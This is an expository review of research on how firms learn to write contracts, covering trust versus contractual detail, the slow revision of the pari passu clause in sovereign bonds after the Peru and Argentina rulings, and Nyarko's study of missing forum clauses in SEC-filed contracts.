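In a doctoral thesis supervised by Crocker, Reynolds (1989) examined whether the tightness of terms in Air Force engine contracts depended on the time until the work was due, uncertainty about the technology, and the firms' reputations. In theory, the Air Force gains more from tight terms when a contractor has a record of disputes, so it should be willing to spend more on drafting them. Uncertainty should have the opposite effect, because it makes a firm price harder to write. According to Argyres and colleagues, Crocker and Reynolds (1993)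 found that contracts for more uncertain projects were indeed less complete. Crocker and Reynolds concluded that the parties choose a degree of completeness that keeps the costs of contracting down.

Even a strong link between past disputes and tight terms would not show what the buyer had learned. The Air Force might learn that a contractor is quarrelsome and insist on a firm price next time, without getting any better at writing contracts. Softstar and HW Inc., by contrast, responded to late notices with a clause about notices. A measure based only on pricing cannot distinguish these two kinds of learning, and Argyres and colleagues note that it also leaves out contingency planning and task description.

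### Do contracts and trust replace each other?

In offshore drilling, the effect of trust seems to be larger. Corts and Singh (2004), in *The Effect of Repeated Interaction on Contract Choice*, found that the more often oil and gas companies dealt with a driller, the less likely they were to choose a fixed-price contract. A driller on a fixed price keeps whatever it saves, so it has a strong incentive to control its costs. Corts and Singh infer that repeated dealing provides some of the same discipline, and that it reduces the need for incentives by more than it reduces the cost of writing them into contracts.

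Another explanation is that oil companies may choose drillers to suit the job. If they give difficult wells to drillers they know, and difficult wells are too unpredictable for a sensible fixed price, familiar drillers will have fewer fixed-price contracts whether or not the companies trust them. Corts and Singh addressed this with instrumental variables. The method requires a factor that affects how often a company and a driller work together but has no other effect on the contract, and it uses only the variation caused by that factor. Few of the studies that find contracts becoming more detailed try anything similar.

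The drilling result and the Compustar result are compatible in principle, because a pricing rule gives the driller an incentive while a task description specifies the work. A company that trusts its driller can relax the incentive, but the driller still has to know where to drill. On this view, trust would replace safeguards but not instructions. The growth of penalties in Ryall and Sampson's contracts doesn't fit this explanation, because penalties are safeguards.

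The organisation theorist Ranjay Gulati argued in *Does Familiarity Breed Trust?*, a 1995 article on alliances, that people who trust each other may choose not to rely on detailed contracts. Ryall and Sampson also cite later work by Gulati and Harbir Singh, which found that firms with previous ties were less likely to choose the more hierarchical ways of controlling an alliance. The weak point in this literature is how it measures trust. Gulati and many after him treated previous dealings as a sign of trust, but studies of learning treat them as a sign of experience. Researchers can therefore use the same measure to attribute shorter contracts to trust and longer ones to learning.

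In a 2002 article on outsourcing, Laura Poppo and Todd Zenger asked whether formal contracts and relationships are substitutes or complements. They found that contracts became more customised as relationships deepened, and argued that the two are complements. In economics, however, two things are complements when having more of one makes the other more valuable. Contracts and trust could grow together for other reasons, for instance because partners who get on well take on bigger projects. Testing whether they are complements in this sense requires data on how the projects turned out. Argyres and colleagues had no such data, and say that they followed Poppo and Zenger in looking for an association instead. In *Testing for the Interaction of Formal and Informal Contracts*, Gil and Zanarone (2014) still described systematic evidence on informal contracts as limited.

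### What cross-sections leave out

Surveys and collections of filed contracts mostly record each pair of firms once. Such a cross-section can show that pairs with a longer history have more detailed contracts, but not whether the history led to the detail or the detail kept the partners together. Even when a sample follows partners over time, as the Compustar sample does, researchers usually have no separate measure of how much the relationship is worth.

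Macchiavello and Morjaria (2023), in *Relational Contracts*, a review of research on informal agreements, describe how they measured the value of Kenyan rose exporters' relationships with foreign buyers. An informal promise can hold only if the future value of the relationship is at least what a partner could gain by cheating today. Ordinary business data record neither quantity, but Kenyan exporters sell roses abroad both through long-term relationships and through an auction in the Netherlands, so the auction price shows what the promised roses would fetch elsewhere. The promise can therefore hold only if δV ≥ p × q, where V is the future value of the relationship to both sides together, δ is the discount applied to that value because it lies in the future, p is the auction price and q is the quantity promised.

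The temptation to break the deal peaks around Valentine's Day, when auction prices are about 40 per cent above those of an average week and the partners trade more. Everyone knows the price will fall again, so a slightly higher peak does not change the value of the relationship, V. If the temptation is already as large as V can support, a rise in the price p must come with a proportional fall in the quantity q. The quantities were consistent with this, so the value of the roses traded that week gives an estimate of V. The average relationship was worth 384 per cent of its weekly turnover, or nearly four weeks' trade. This estimate is not direct evidence about written terms, but with a similar figure for pairs of firms that also write contracts, a regression could include the value of the relationship and the amount of past experience as separate variables.

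Another way around the problem is to use a natural experiment, an outside event that changes conditions for some contracts and not for others. *Contracting officer workload, incomplete contracting, and contractual terms* uses retirements among US government procurement officials, and covers 150,000 contracts from 85 procurement offices over 11 years. Officials left with more work after the retirements used competitive procedures and firm fixed prices less often, and both the risk of renegotiation and costs rose.

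This supports the cost half of the Harrow and Pell calculation, because contracts became less complete when there was less time to write them. It also suggests a confounding factor that studies of repeated dealing seldom consider. An overworked office may return to a supplier it knows to avoid running a competition, and may also sign looser terms. Repeated dealing and incomplete contracts would then appear together even if trust played no part.

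### What partners conclude from experience

Counting previous deals gives a project that ended in a quarrel the same weight as one that went well. Weber (2017), in *A Sociocognitive View of Repeated Interfirm Exchanges*, objects to this and to the assumption in most work on learning to contract that managers interpret their experience without bias. According to Weber, managers first judge whether the partner behaved well or badly, then decide why, and then change the contract, leave it alone or deal with the matter some other way.

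Mistakes arise at the second step. People tend to attribute an outsider's good behaviour to circumstances and its bad behaviour to character. Suppose Pell delivers on time under a contract with a penalty for lateness. Harrow's managers may credit the penalty and keep it, and never find out whether Pell would have been punctual without it. If a flood then makes Pell late, they may decide that Pell is careless and add a second penalty. A regression would count the longer contract as learning, though the managers have drawn the wrong lesson both times.

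The wording of the earlier contract affects these judgements too. Firms can write a contract for two years and a possible third either as a three-year contract with a right to end early or as a two-year contract with a right to extend. Weber calls the first a prevention frame, which makes people watch for failures, and the second a promotion frame, which encourages them to try for something better. Lawyers tend to write prevention contracts, by temperament and training. In the Harrow example, prevention wording would make the managers more alert to the late delivery and give them little reason to think about the punctual one.

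Weber also separates trust in a partner's competence from trust in its integrity. A customer who thinks its developer is honest but not very competent might want fewer safeguards and a more detailed task description. A single variable for trust would average the two. Weber offers this as an explanation for why studies disagree about whether trust replaces contracts, and it may be part of the reason. However, the article only sets out propositions and does not test them on contracts.

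### Why some firms learn little

Most of the regressions estimate an average effect of experience, which can hide firms that gain nothing from it. Hallberg studied obstacles to learning in five buyer-supplier relationships, using 42 interviews, contracts and internal documents. He chose relationships whose partners had revised the contract at least once, so the sample probably leaves out the firms that learn least. Even so, he found little learning. Only three of the five main revisions came from something the partners had discovered during the work. The other two followed a change in the business, such as a supplier's investment in new capacity.

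One obstacle was that, unlike at Softstar, the people who ran into problems with a contract did not write the next one. At an engineering company that Hallberg calls ManComp, the market department negotiated with customers and handed each project to a production unit once the contract was signed. In one project, the product failed a test, and the production unit discovered that the quality requirements were unclear. The partners corrected the specification, but by then the market department, which would negotiate the next contract, had stepped back from the project.

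Sometimes nobody was responsible for the contract. For its latest projects, EduComp, which runs schools, had not agreed a construction contract with a developer it trusted. The project coordinator did not really know why, and said, "It hasn't been on my desk."

Templates were another obstacle. ConComp, a large consumer goods firm, had used the same ones since at least the 1990s. Its buyers could negotiate the price, volume and duration, but not the wording. Hallberg argues that templates make new lessons hard to add, because any change needs approval from senior managers and has to suit many partners. By contrast, nobody at MedComp, which had about 20 employees, closely examined the template its operations manager had found on the internet.

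Trust can also get in the way of learning. Managers at several of the firms said they relied on good relationships to manage their suppliers, and MedComp's operations manager had almost never needed to go back to a contract. People who never consult a contract are unlikely to discover its flaws. In a regression, such a firm would look like evidence that trust replaces contractual detail, although its managers might have wanted a better clause if they had known theirs was poor.

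ResComp, a research organisation whose lawyers worked inside the purchasing department and followed projects to the end, was the only firm that revised its safeguards because of experience. Its contract for a technical system included heavy liquidated damages, sums fixed in advance that a late supplier has to pay. The supplier was late, partly because ResComp kept changing what it wanted. ResComp gave up its claim because it feared that enforcing the penalties would spoil the remaining installation and maintenance work. This is only one case, and ResComp differed from the other firms in several ways, but here a firm with closely involved lawyers learned to be less strict.

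All of this assumes that better contracting is good for both partners, which Hallberg (2024) disputes in *Asymmetric contracting capabilities and the entropic effect of learning to contract*. He argues that one partner usually learns faster and can use its skill to get favourable terms that the other does not fully understand. The stronger partner would then prefer complex contracts, and the weaker one simple contracts whose effects it can predict. He presents no data, but Rosacom's lawyers did find a commission above the industry standard in its partner's draft. If he is right, some of the growth in contract detail that researchers attribute to learning in their regressions comes from one side learning at the other's expense. A researcher would need to know who proposed each clause to find out how much.

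## Court rulings as tests: the equal-ranking clause in government bonds

Researchers who count clauses seldom know what two firms had recently experienced, or when. A published court ruling has a known date, so it can serve as a natural experiment. When a judge interprets a standard clause in a way its users never wanted, every lawyer who uses the same wording learns of the flaw at about the same time. The best-studied case is the equal-ranking clause in bonds that governments sell abroad. A court in Brussels ruled on it in 2000 and courts in New York did so from 2011, so drafters had two chances to learn.

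### One clause, two readings

A bond is a loan that investors can sell to one another. Governments that borrow abroad usually choose the law of New York or England to govern their bonds, and their lawyers base each new bond on earlier ones. Almost all of these bonds contain a pari passu clause (Latin for "on an equal footing"). In the plainest version, the government says that its bonds "rank and will rank without any preference among themselves" and equally with its other foreign debt.

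Most bond lawyers took the equal-ranking clause as a promise that the government would not pass a law ranking these bondholders below others. On the other reading, the government must not pay some bondholders while others of equal rank go unpaid. The difference matters when a government runs short of money, because no bankruptcy court can impose a settlement on a country's creditors. The government has to offer them new bonds worth less and hope that they accept. A creditor who refuses is called a holdout.

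Suppose a country cannot repay $1 billion of old bonds and offers to swap each for a new bond with 30 per cent of the face value. Holders of $900 million accept and receive $270 million of new bonds, which pay 5 per cent interest, or $13.5 million a year. A fund that owns the other $100 million refuses, and the full amount is overdue. The country then sets aside $13.5 million for the first interest payment on the new bonds.

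If the clause concerns only legal rank, the country can pay the $13.5 million to the holders who accepted its exchange offer. It still owes the fund $100 million, and the fund can still sue. If the clause requires proportional payment, the country has to divide the $13.5 million among all the creditors with payments due, who are owed $113.5 million in total. Each gets about 11.9 cents on the dollar. The fund takes $11.9 million, the holders who accepted share $1.6 million, and the country is now in default on its new bonds as well. To pay those holders in full, it would also have to pay the fund its whole $100 million. The fund would then collect 100 cents on the dollar where the others had settled for 30, and few holders would accept the next such offer.

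### From Peru to Argentina

In 1983 Peru guaranteed the foreign borrowings of two Peruvian banks, and some years later Peru and both banks defaulted. As Bratton recounts in *Pari Passu and a Distressed Sovereign's Rational Choices*, most of the lenders agreed in 1996 to exchange their claims for bonds with a lower principal or a lower interest rate. Elliott Associates, an American investment fund, refused and sued. Andreas Lowenfeld, a law professor, argued in a declaration for the lawsuit dated 31 August 2000 that someone who borrows from Tom, Dick and Harry cannot pay Tom and Dick in full and leave Harry whatever remains. Less than four weeks later, the Brussels Court of Appeal granted Elliott an injunction against Peru.

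*Boilerplate, Contract Interpretation and Pari Passu* (Buchheit, 2017) traces the proportional reading to that declaration and points out that Lowenfeld cited no authority for it. Buchheit was not neutral, since his law firm represented Argentina in the later case. But he had published the opposite reading in 1991, long before either dispute reached a court. At that time he advised governments that they could discriminate among creditors in practice as long as they did not pass a law to justify it.

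Argentina restructured its defaulted debt in 2005 and 2010, but NML Capital, a fund connected with Elliott, refused the terms. In December 2011 a federal judge in New York ruled that Argentina had broken its equal-ranking, or pari passu, clause. He then barred it from paying the bondholders who had accepted the restructuring unless it also made proportional payments to the holdouts. The appeals court upheld him in October 2012, relying on a second sentence in Argentina's clause, which said that the country's "payment obligations" would rank at least equally with its other foreign debt. In a 2013 ruling, the court said that governments and lenders were free to "draft different pari passu clauses" in future. The Supreme Court declined to hear Argentina's appeal in June 2014, and Argentina eventually settled with the holdouts for billions of dollars.

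In December 2016 the New York trial court narrowed its own reading, holding that a government does not break the clause merely by leaving a defaulted debt unpaid. Argentina had done more than that by passing a law in 2005 that forbade any settlement with the holdouts, and its officials had said repeatedly that they would never pay. The narrower reading is close to what Buchheit had written in 1991. Lawyers who had expected the courts to correct the proportional reading were largely right, but the correction came too late to help Argentina.

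### Eleven years with little change

Few drafters deleted or clarified the clause soon after the Brussels ruling, although we would expect them to if they learn from disputes. In *The Three and a Half Minute Transaction*, Gulati and Scott (2013) found that drafters had not tried to clarify it in more than 90 per cent of the contracts issued afterwards.

Bond lawyers responded to the Brussels ruling by changing another part of the contract and left the pari passu wording as it was. Until then, bonds under New York law required every creditor to agree before the government could change the main terms, so a single holdout could block a deal. Between late 2001 and mid-2003, lawyers and officials agreed on collective action clauses, which let a majority, typically 75 per cent, bind everyone else. These clauses made holding out harder, though a fund that bought more than a quarter of one bond could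 still block a change to it.

*Variation in Boilerplate* (2017), by Choi, Gulati and Scott, compares the two repairs. The voting clause needed pages of new provisions and was ready in about two and a half years. The pari passu clause needed only a few words deleted but took about fifteen years. Choi, Gulati and Scott think lawyers could agree on the voting clause because they understood it. They admit the comparison is imperfect. A voting clause helps against every kind of holdout, so people may have fixed the more useful term first.

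Waiting also had some merit. Bernstein (2017), in *Black Hole Apparitions*, notes that people in the market discounted the Brussels ruling because they did not expect more important courts to follow it. That forecast was sensible, since the foreign ruling did not bind judges in New York or London, but it turned out to be wrong.

### What drafters did after the New York rulings

The New York decisions are the better test because they were clearly relevant to everyone who sold bonds under New York law. Choi and colleagues collected 829 bond offerings that 92 governments made between June 2011, six months before the first ruling, and December 2016. They excluded bonds under the borrower's own law, which a government can rewrite, leaving 691 offerings by 90 governments.

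They sorted the clauses into four versions. The plain version promises only equal rank. A second adds "in right of payment" or similar words, as Argentina's clause did. A third, rare version promises outright that the government will pay its debts equally. The fourth is any of these with an exception for mandatory law, which lets the government change its position by passing a statute. Their counts by year were as follows.

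| Year | Offerings | Plain equal rank | Equal rank in payment | With mandatory-law exception | Explicit equal payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 (from June) | 53 | 22.6% | 30.2% | 47.2% | 0.0% |
| 2012 | 133 | 25.6% | 24.8% | 47.4% | 2.3% |
| 2013 | 131 | 17.6% | 34.4% | 47.3% | 0.8% |
| 2014 | 131 | 26.0% | 31.3% | 41.2% | 1.5% |
| 2015 | 122 | 47.5% | 20.5% | 32.0% | 0.0% |
| 2016 | 121 | 69.4% | 8.3% | 21.5% | 0.8% |

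The payment wording was more common in 2013, the year after Argentina lost its appeal, than when the case began. The mix of governments that borrow changes from year to year, so this doesn't show that anyone wanted the wording, but governments were slow to drop it. Before October 2014, only four governments changed the core of their clause. Three of them had used the payment wording, and the fourth had promised equal payment outright.

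A larger group kept the clause but added a note about it. Some warned investors in the sales document that a court might read the clause as the judge in Argentina's case had, and others added a sentence saying how they understood it. Choi and colleagues treat these notes as attempts to give a future judge evidence without admitting that the old wording was wrong. Of the governments with the payment wording, 38 per cent made some change in this period, against 18 per cent of those with the plain version and 11 per cent of those with the mandatory-law exception. Choi and colleagues found no statistically reliable sign that the payment group was quicker to add notes, but each group had only about twenty governments, so the test could easily miss a real difference. The percentages suggest that the drafters most exposed to the ruling reacted more, though timidly.

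The 691 offerings also involved fewer than 691 separate drafting decisions. Gelpern explains in *The importance of being standard* that a government often signs one master agreement and sells many bonds under it over several years, changing only the currency, the interest rate and the repayment date. A new bond may contain an old clause because nobody had reopened the master agreement since 2009.

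### What moved the market in 2014

The clause began to change quickly in late 2014. Ten governments dropped the payment wording between October 2014 and December 2016, and twelve dropped the mandatory-law exception. By 2016 the plain version, also the oldest, had risen to 69 per cent of offerings.

In August 2014 the International Capital Market Association, a trade body for banks and investors in the bond market, published a model clause that kept the promise of equal rank and added that the issuer had no duty to make equal or proportional payments. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) recommended similar wording that October. In the same month, leading bond lawyers met at Columbia Law School and again at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Government debt managers also attended sessions on the clause at the IMF's annual meeting with the World Bank. Two of the three researchers had organised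 the Columbia meeting to find out why nobody was changing the clause, and they concede that the meeting may have helped to change it.

The Supreme Court's refusal in June 2014 to hear Argentina's appeal fits the timing almost as well. It ended any hope that a higher American court would correct the ruling, so lawyers who were waiting for a correction would have started redrafting at about the same time without any meetings. The data cannot separate the two explanations, but the refusal alone does not explain why the lawyers moved to one version. Lawyers who redrafted separately would probably have produced several.

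Choi and colleagues reject the explanation that governments changed the clause under pressure from the IMF, which lends to countries in financial trouble and published scorecards showing who had adopted the new wording. They point out that the twelve governments that gave up the mandatory-law exception became slightly more exposed to holdouts, which the IMF would not have wanted. And of 24 governments that changed their core wording, 22 also made other changes that the IMF was not monitoring, such as stating that the clause did not require proportional payment or limiting it to foreign debt.

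Neither reason is very strong. A body that promotes a model clause usually wants everyone to use the same one, even if a few users lose some protection. The association's model clause already contained both the statement and the limit, so a government that copied the whole clause would have counted as taking extra steps. The pattern suggests that lawyers who had copied one text for years now had a better one to copy.

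In *Revising Boilerplate*, Choi, Scott and Gulati (2020) looked at transactions by private and public companies and again found that widespread change depended on an event that brought an industry together. The engineers at Softstar and HW Inc. learned differently, since they needed only each other's agreement to put a schedule in the next contract.

### How wording loses its meaning

Choi and colleagues explain the delay with an idea from *The Black Hole Problem in Commercial Boilerplate* (2017). When lawyers repeat a clause for so long that they no longer know what it is for, and no court or industry body says what it means, the clause loses its meaning and becomes a "contractual black hole". As the meaning fades, small variations in the wording appear and persist because nobody knows enough to object to them. Choi and colleagues call a clause with such variations a "grey hole", and think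 grey holes are more common than black holes.

The variations can build up without anyone intending them. Suppose a lawyer in 1995 copies an old bond and adds "in right of payment" after "rank equally" because the sentence reads better. The bank's lawyer checks only that the contract has a pari passu clause. The bond sells and becomes a precedent, and the next lawyer to copy it can't tell that those four words were a matter of taste. Another lawyer adds the mandatory-law exception to a different precedent. Twenty years later there are several versions, each used by many countries, and a judge who has to interpret one will reasonably ask why the parties chose those words.

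Investors do little to catch this. Gelpern's example is a Bloomberg screen that shows "Yes" beside the name of each standard clause a bond contains but doesn't show the wording. *Argentina's (not so) unusual pari passu clause*, a November 2012 guest post on the law blog Credit Slips, reported that nearly half of a sample of bonds from the 2000s had wording that worked the same way as Argentina's. The share had grown over time, and lawyers' explanations for the clause mostly did not fit the data.

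Copying has produced similar effects outside the bond market. Anderson and Manns (2019), in *Boiling Down Boilerplate in M&A Agreements*, found that standard passages in merger agreements come to differ even when lawyers copy them from the same original.

The main evidence that the variations in bonds were accidental is that most governments, once they began revising their clauses, converged on the plain version, whether their old wording was riskier or safer. If each had chosen its version to suit itself, those with the payment wording would have looked for new words that restored the level of risk they had wanted, and the others would have left their clauses alone. The judges had also been selective about which differences mattered. They treated the word "payment" as a meaningful departure from the plain version, but then read the payment wording almost as if it explicitly promised equal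 payment.

Buchheit disputes that the clause had lost its meaning. The association of New York's largest banks told the court in 2004 that people in the market did not take it to require proportional payment. For forty years governments in trouble had paid some creditors and not others despite the clause, and commentators had uniformly read it as a promise of equal rank. These facts are good evidence that lawyers did not think the clause required proportional payment, but weaker evidence that anyone knew what it was for in a modern bond. Before 2011, bond lawyers were probably quite sure the clause was harmless without being able to say why it was there.

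### Was it sensible to leave the clause alone?

The argument for leaving the clause alone is that it rarely matters. Baird (2017), in *Pari Passu Clauses and the Skeuomorph Problem in Contract Law*, observes that it applies only after a default, that few governments default, and that bond buyers spend their effort estimating the risk of default itself. He compares the clause to a keyboard layout, which is good enough that nobody gains by being the only person to change it. He also notes that many ordinary contracts still say they end if one party files for bankruptcy, although American law has made such clauses unenforceable since 1978.

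Changing the clause also carried risks. Bernstein adds that governments feared a rating agency might react badly to an altered clause, while no agency was marking them down for the old one. Investors may suspect that a government preparing for a restructuring expects one. Buchheit says the banks that sell bonds fear most that buyers will demand a higher interest rate for unusual wording.

Issuing a new bond leaves the older ones in force, some of them for thirty years, whereas a new version of a behaviour specification replaces the previous one. If a government corrected the clause in its new bonds, a holdout could argue in court that the clause in the old bonds must have meant something else.

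Invented figures show how these costs compare. Suppose the clause would cost investors 2 cents on the dollar in a default, through delay and lawsuits. For a government with a 1 in 1,000 chance of default each year, the expected loss on a $1 billion bond is $20,000 a year. If buyers charged an extra hundredth of a percentage point for unfamiliar wording, fixing the clause would cost $100,000 a year, so this government should leave it alone. A government with a 1 in 20 chance of default would save up to $1 million a year and should fix the clause, provided buyers noticed the improvement and paid for it.

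The record partly supports this. Governments that had defaulted in the previous ten years, such as Greece, Ecuador and Ukraine, were much more likely than others to add explanatory notes before October 2014, although none of them had started with the payment wording. The estimate is imprecise because few governments changed their wording in that period. Old bonds also appear to have made change harder. Before October 2014, governments that had sold no bonds between 2006 and mid-2011 used the payment wording in 13.5 per cent of their offerings, against 32.9 per cent for governments with earlier bonds. Afterwards the two groups were about the same. Some of the early gap could have come from newcomers hiring different law firms, but we would expect the gap to close when all governments changed their wording together if old bonds had been holding the others back.

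Evidence from prices is limited. Choi and colleagues coded the wording of the bonds but did not compare their interest rates. They show that governments sold trillions of dollars of bonds with the uncorrected clause. If buyers had demanded much more interest because of it, a government could have borrowed more cheaply by dropping it, and its bankers would have had good reason to say so. So the clause probably cost any single borrower very little. In a 2018 post on Columbia Law School's blog, the same three researchers still called the pricing of collective rights in Venezuela's bonds "puzzling".

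A small effect on price also fits both accounts, because buyers would ignore the clause if the risk was tiny or if nobody understood it. It would be hard to tell the two apart even with very good data on interest rates. A cost too small to notice in one bond can still be large across a whole market. Baird puts the legal fees alone in the tens of millions of dollars, which he counts as pure waste.

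A bolder defence is that governments chose risky wording on purpose. A country that makes its own default painful gives investors a reason to trust it, and Marcel Kahan and Shmuel Leshem have argued that different versions of the clause could strike different balances. Baird calls the idea "too clever" because the versions do not vary across borrowers as it would require. The idea also doesn't fit well with what happened in 2015 and 2016, when governments gave up the versions they had supposedly chosen within about two years.

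The defence based on small risks is much better, but it only explains why each government acted as it did on its own. Nearly all of them were better off once they had changed the clause together, and they could have done so in 2001. The lawyers seem to have acted sensibly on each deal, yet a flaw that everyone knew about stayed in new bonds for fourteen years.

### Clauses with an owner

Nobody was responsible for the pari passu clause until the trade association published its version. Each law firm maintained its own precedents and could not change what other firms used. Drahozal (2024), in *Third-Party Boilerplate Providers and Contractual Black Holes*, argues that terms written by trade associations and sellers of standard forms should be less likely to lose their meaning and more likely to change after a mistaken ruling. These providers are more often non-profits, and their product is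 the wording.

Bernstein describes how the National Grain and Feed Association in the United States settles disputes between its members by arbitration and publishes the arbitrators' reasons on its website. If a trade rule is unclear or leads to a bad result, the arbitrators apply it as written, say so, and ask the rules committee to consider revising it. The committee typically does, so a dispute leads almost automatically to better wording for everyone. By contrast, the New York judges could only tell governments that they were free to draft something different.

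Gelpern wants something similar for government bonds. A central body would write and update the common terms, each bond would refer to them, and any departure would appear in a separate document where people could see it. She expects resistance because governments and creditors would have to agree on who does the drafting, lawyers and bankers would lose fees and influence, and some borrowers and investors benefit from odd wording that nobody notices.

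The 2014 model clause fixed only the wording it covered. In *Contractual Landmines*, Scott, Choi and Gulati (2024) examined a random sample of government bonds and found seventeen kinds of irregular wording that could hurt one side in a default. They counted an irregularity only if somebody had already used it to bargain for a better deal. Some were drafting mistakes, and others were terms that lawyers had carried over from company bonds, where they made more sense. But many looked like deliberate changes that favoured the borrower, which weakens the researchers' earlier view that the variation was random, at least outside the pari passu clause. When sanctions after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine made a Russian default look certain, investors read Russia's bonds closely and found more than half a dozen such terms.

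## Half a million filed contracts and the missing choice of court

Government bonds are an unusual place to look for sticky terms, because most buyers had no part in writing the bond and few lawyers could say what the pari passu clause was for. Nyarko (2019), in *Stickiness and Incomplete Contracts*, asked whether a simple term can also stick in ordinary business contracts, where each side has a lawyer who can object to the other's draft. He picked the forum clause, which names the court or arbitrator that will hear a dispute. It is short, and American law students learn about it in their first year. He collected about half a million contracts that companies filed with the US securities regulator between 2000 and 2016, and found that more than half had no such clause.

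A forum clause is different from a choice-of-law clause, which specifies the state whose law applies. A contract can choose Illinois law and leave open whether a judge in Illinois, Delaware or Texas will apply it. If the parties name no forum, whoever sues can pick any court that has authority over the other side. For a company, that traditionally meant any state with which it had enough contact, and courts disagreed about how much was enough. Some looked at where the parties had negotiated or performed the contract, and others required only that the company do regular business in the state.

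The choice of court seems to matter. Kevin Clermont and Theodore Eisenberg studied three million federal civil cases from 1979 to 1991. Nyarko calculates from their figures that plaintiffs won 82 per cent of contract cases that stayed in the court they had chosen, but only 54 per cent of those that a judge had transferred. Part of the gap may exist because plaintiffs with weak cases are more likely to sue in an unlikely court. Even so, parties filed almost as many transfer requests as there were trials, so litigators evidently think the choice of court is worth contesting.

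### Sprint and Huron

In the 1990s the American telephone company Sprint set up a programme that came to include ten regional firms, called affiliates. They built wireless networks and sold services under Sprint's name, and in return Sprint promised not to compete with them in their areas. The agreements had a choice-of-law clause, but their only forum clause was an arbitration clause that covered certain subjects and excluded injunctions.

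In December 2004 Sprint announced a merger with Nextel, a rival with shops in some of the same areas. Affiliates sued in parallel in Delaware and Illinois to stop the merger. In one suit, a Delaware court had to apply Pennsylvania law.

In July 2005, during the dispute over Nextel, Sprint negotiated an agreement that kept the claims in the courts where they were already pending and coordinated the exchange of evidence. It also added forum clauses to its contracts with affiliates. But affiliates sued in both states again in 2008, this time over Sprint's plan for a joint company with Clearwire. In all, Sprint bought eight of the ten affiliates, the largest of them for $4.3 billion in February 2006.

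Nyarko attributes the purchases to the cost and complexity of the lawsuits, which probably overstates the effect of the missing clause. A forum clause would have spared Sprint a second set of proceedings and the risk of conflicting rulings, but the affiliates would still have had their complaint that Sprint had broken its promise not to compete.

The case is better evidence about learning. Sprint added the clause to its own contracts once the gap had become a problem, much as Softstar and HW Inc. put a schedule in the contract after an open one had failed. Sprint had used almost identical agreements with all its affiliates, so the gap in its template was repeated in ten relationships.

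Huron, a consulting company in Chicago, had no such trouble to learn from. In 2007 it announced the purchase of three businesses, for $60 million, $65 million and $30 million. All three contracts chose Illinois law and none named a forum. They used the same font and layout, and all three put the choice of law under the rare heading "Applicable Law". A different law firm represented each seller, but the same partner at the firm now called Mayer Brown represented Huron every time. That partner presumably supplied the template, and none of the sellers' firms added the missing forum clause.

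### Finding the clauses with software

Nyarko wrote software to read the contracts, since there were too many to read by hand. He began with 780,689 agreements and dropped 272,837 duplicates and amendments, which left 507,852 contracts from 18,641 companies. Dropping the amendments makes sense for counting separate deals, but it also removes documents like the ones Sprint used to repair its agreements. The data can therefore show whether new contracts had a choice-of-court clause, but not whether companies later added one to old contracts.

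He drew a random sample of 48,949 paragraphs and marked by hand which ones were forum clauses. He used most of the sample to train a naive Bayes classifier, which estimated how typical words such as "jurisdiction", "venue" and "inconvenient" are of clauses that name a court, and used those estimates to predict whether a new paragraph was a forum clause. He then compared its predictions with his own markings on the remaining paragraphs. Arbitration clauses usually name a known arbitration body, so simple handwritten rules were enough to find them.

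The software classified 99.88 per cent of paragraphs correctly, but very few paragraphs in a contract are court clauses, so a program that always answered "no" would also be right nearly every time. Two other measures are more useful. The software found 94 per cent of the real court clauses, and 89 per cent of the paragraphs it flagged really were court clauses. For every 100 real clauses, it therefore missed 6 and wrongly flagged about 12 other paragraphs. If anything it overcounts slightly, so its errors can't explain why so many contracts seem to lack the clause.

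By this count, 44 per cent of the contracts had a forum clause and 75 per cent had a choice-of-law clause. More contracts specified courts (30 per cent) than arbitration (19 per cent), even though, as *We'll See You in . . . Court!* (Nyarko, 2018) points out, people widely assume that sophisticated firms prefer arbitration for international deals.

The 44 per cent figure overstates the gap in negotiated deals. The filings include stock option plans, pension plans and executive severance agreements, which are the least likely to have a forum clause. Among joint-venture agreements, 61 per cent had one, according to a review on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship. Nyarko could identify a law firm in 105,746 contracts, mostly from the clause that says where to send formal notices. Of these, 74 per cent had a forum clause and 94 per cent had a choice-of-law clause, so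 lawyers who nearly always specified the governing law still left out the court about a quarter of the time.

### The law firm, the company and the deal

Few companies in the data were consistent about forum clauses. The typical company named a court in about half of its contracts, whereas if companies had policies on these clauses, most would include them nearly always or nearly never. Some of this variation comes from the mix of documents, since the same company may sign a loan agreement with the clause and a pension plan without it.

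Nyarko compared pairs of contracts between the same parties, of the same type and in the same industry. When the same law firm had worked on both, the chance that only one had a forum clause was between 13 and 23 per cent, depending on the statistical model. A change of law firm raised that chance by another 15 to 23 percentage points, roughly doubling it. A change of general counsel, the company's chief in-house lawyer, had no consistent effect, and any effect was at most about six points. That test is weaker, though, because his data covered only general counsel still in the job.

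If 74 per cent of contracts have the clause, two contracts picked at random will differ in whether they have it about 38 per cent of the time (2 × 0.74 × 0.26). Nyarko's estimates imply about the same rate for two contracts between the same parties with different law firms. Once the law firm changes, knowing who the parties are seems to help little in predicting whether the clause will be there. Pairs with the same law firm still differed fairly often, so a firm does not have one template that everybody in it uses.

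Companies might also choose law firms for reasons connected with the clause. If one firm attracted clients from Delaware, for whom the choice of court matters more, and another attracted clients who rarely sue, the firms' contracts would differ because their clients did. Nyarko therefore looked at clients who had to leave their law firm because it collapsed. Law firms usually collapse suddenly, because once a few partners leave, the others rush out like depositors in a bank run.

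When a law firm collapsed and its clients moved to new firms, the change made a significant difference to whether their contracts included a forum clause. If clients had been choosing firms that suited their needs, they would have replaced the collapsed firm with a similar one, and their contracts before and after would have matched about as often as if the firm had survived. Nyarko also traced 49 lawyers who had moved from collapsed firms to new ones. Those who changed their practice on forum clauses were about 1.7 percentage points less likely to keep a client, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

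The result for the 49 lawyers is not surprising, because hardly anyone would leave a trusted lawyer over a forum clause. The comparison of contracts before and after a collapse is more useful, because it weakens the argument that a law firm's habits only reflect the needs of the clients who come to it.

### Whose draft came first

When two law firms negotiate, one sends the other a draft. Nyarko wanted to know whether the second firm changes the draft, but the filed contracts don't show who wrote it. He inferred this from similar contracts that each firm had produced in the previous year without the other's involvement. A program compared the opening tenth of each one with the opening tenth of the new contract and scored their similarity from 0 to 100, ignoring typing errors and changed names. He kept only the cases where one firm's closest match scored at least 90, which meant the openings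 were practically copies, and the other's scored 70 or less.

When the template had a forum clause, the final contract had one 87 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent when the template had none. *The (W)hole Story*, Nyarko's summary for an Oxford law blog, gives slightly different figures of 90 and 16 per cent. The receiving firm's usual practice had practically no effect, and its lawyers accepted drafts with or without the clause, whatever they normally did.

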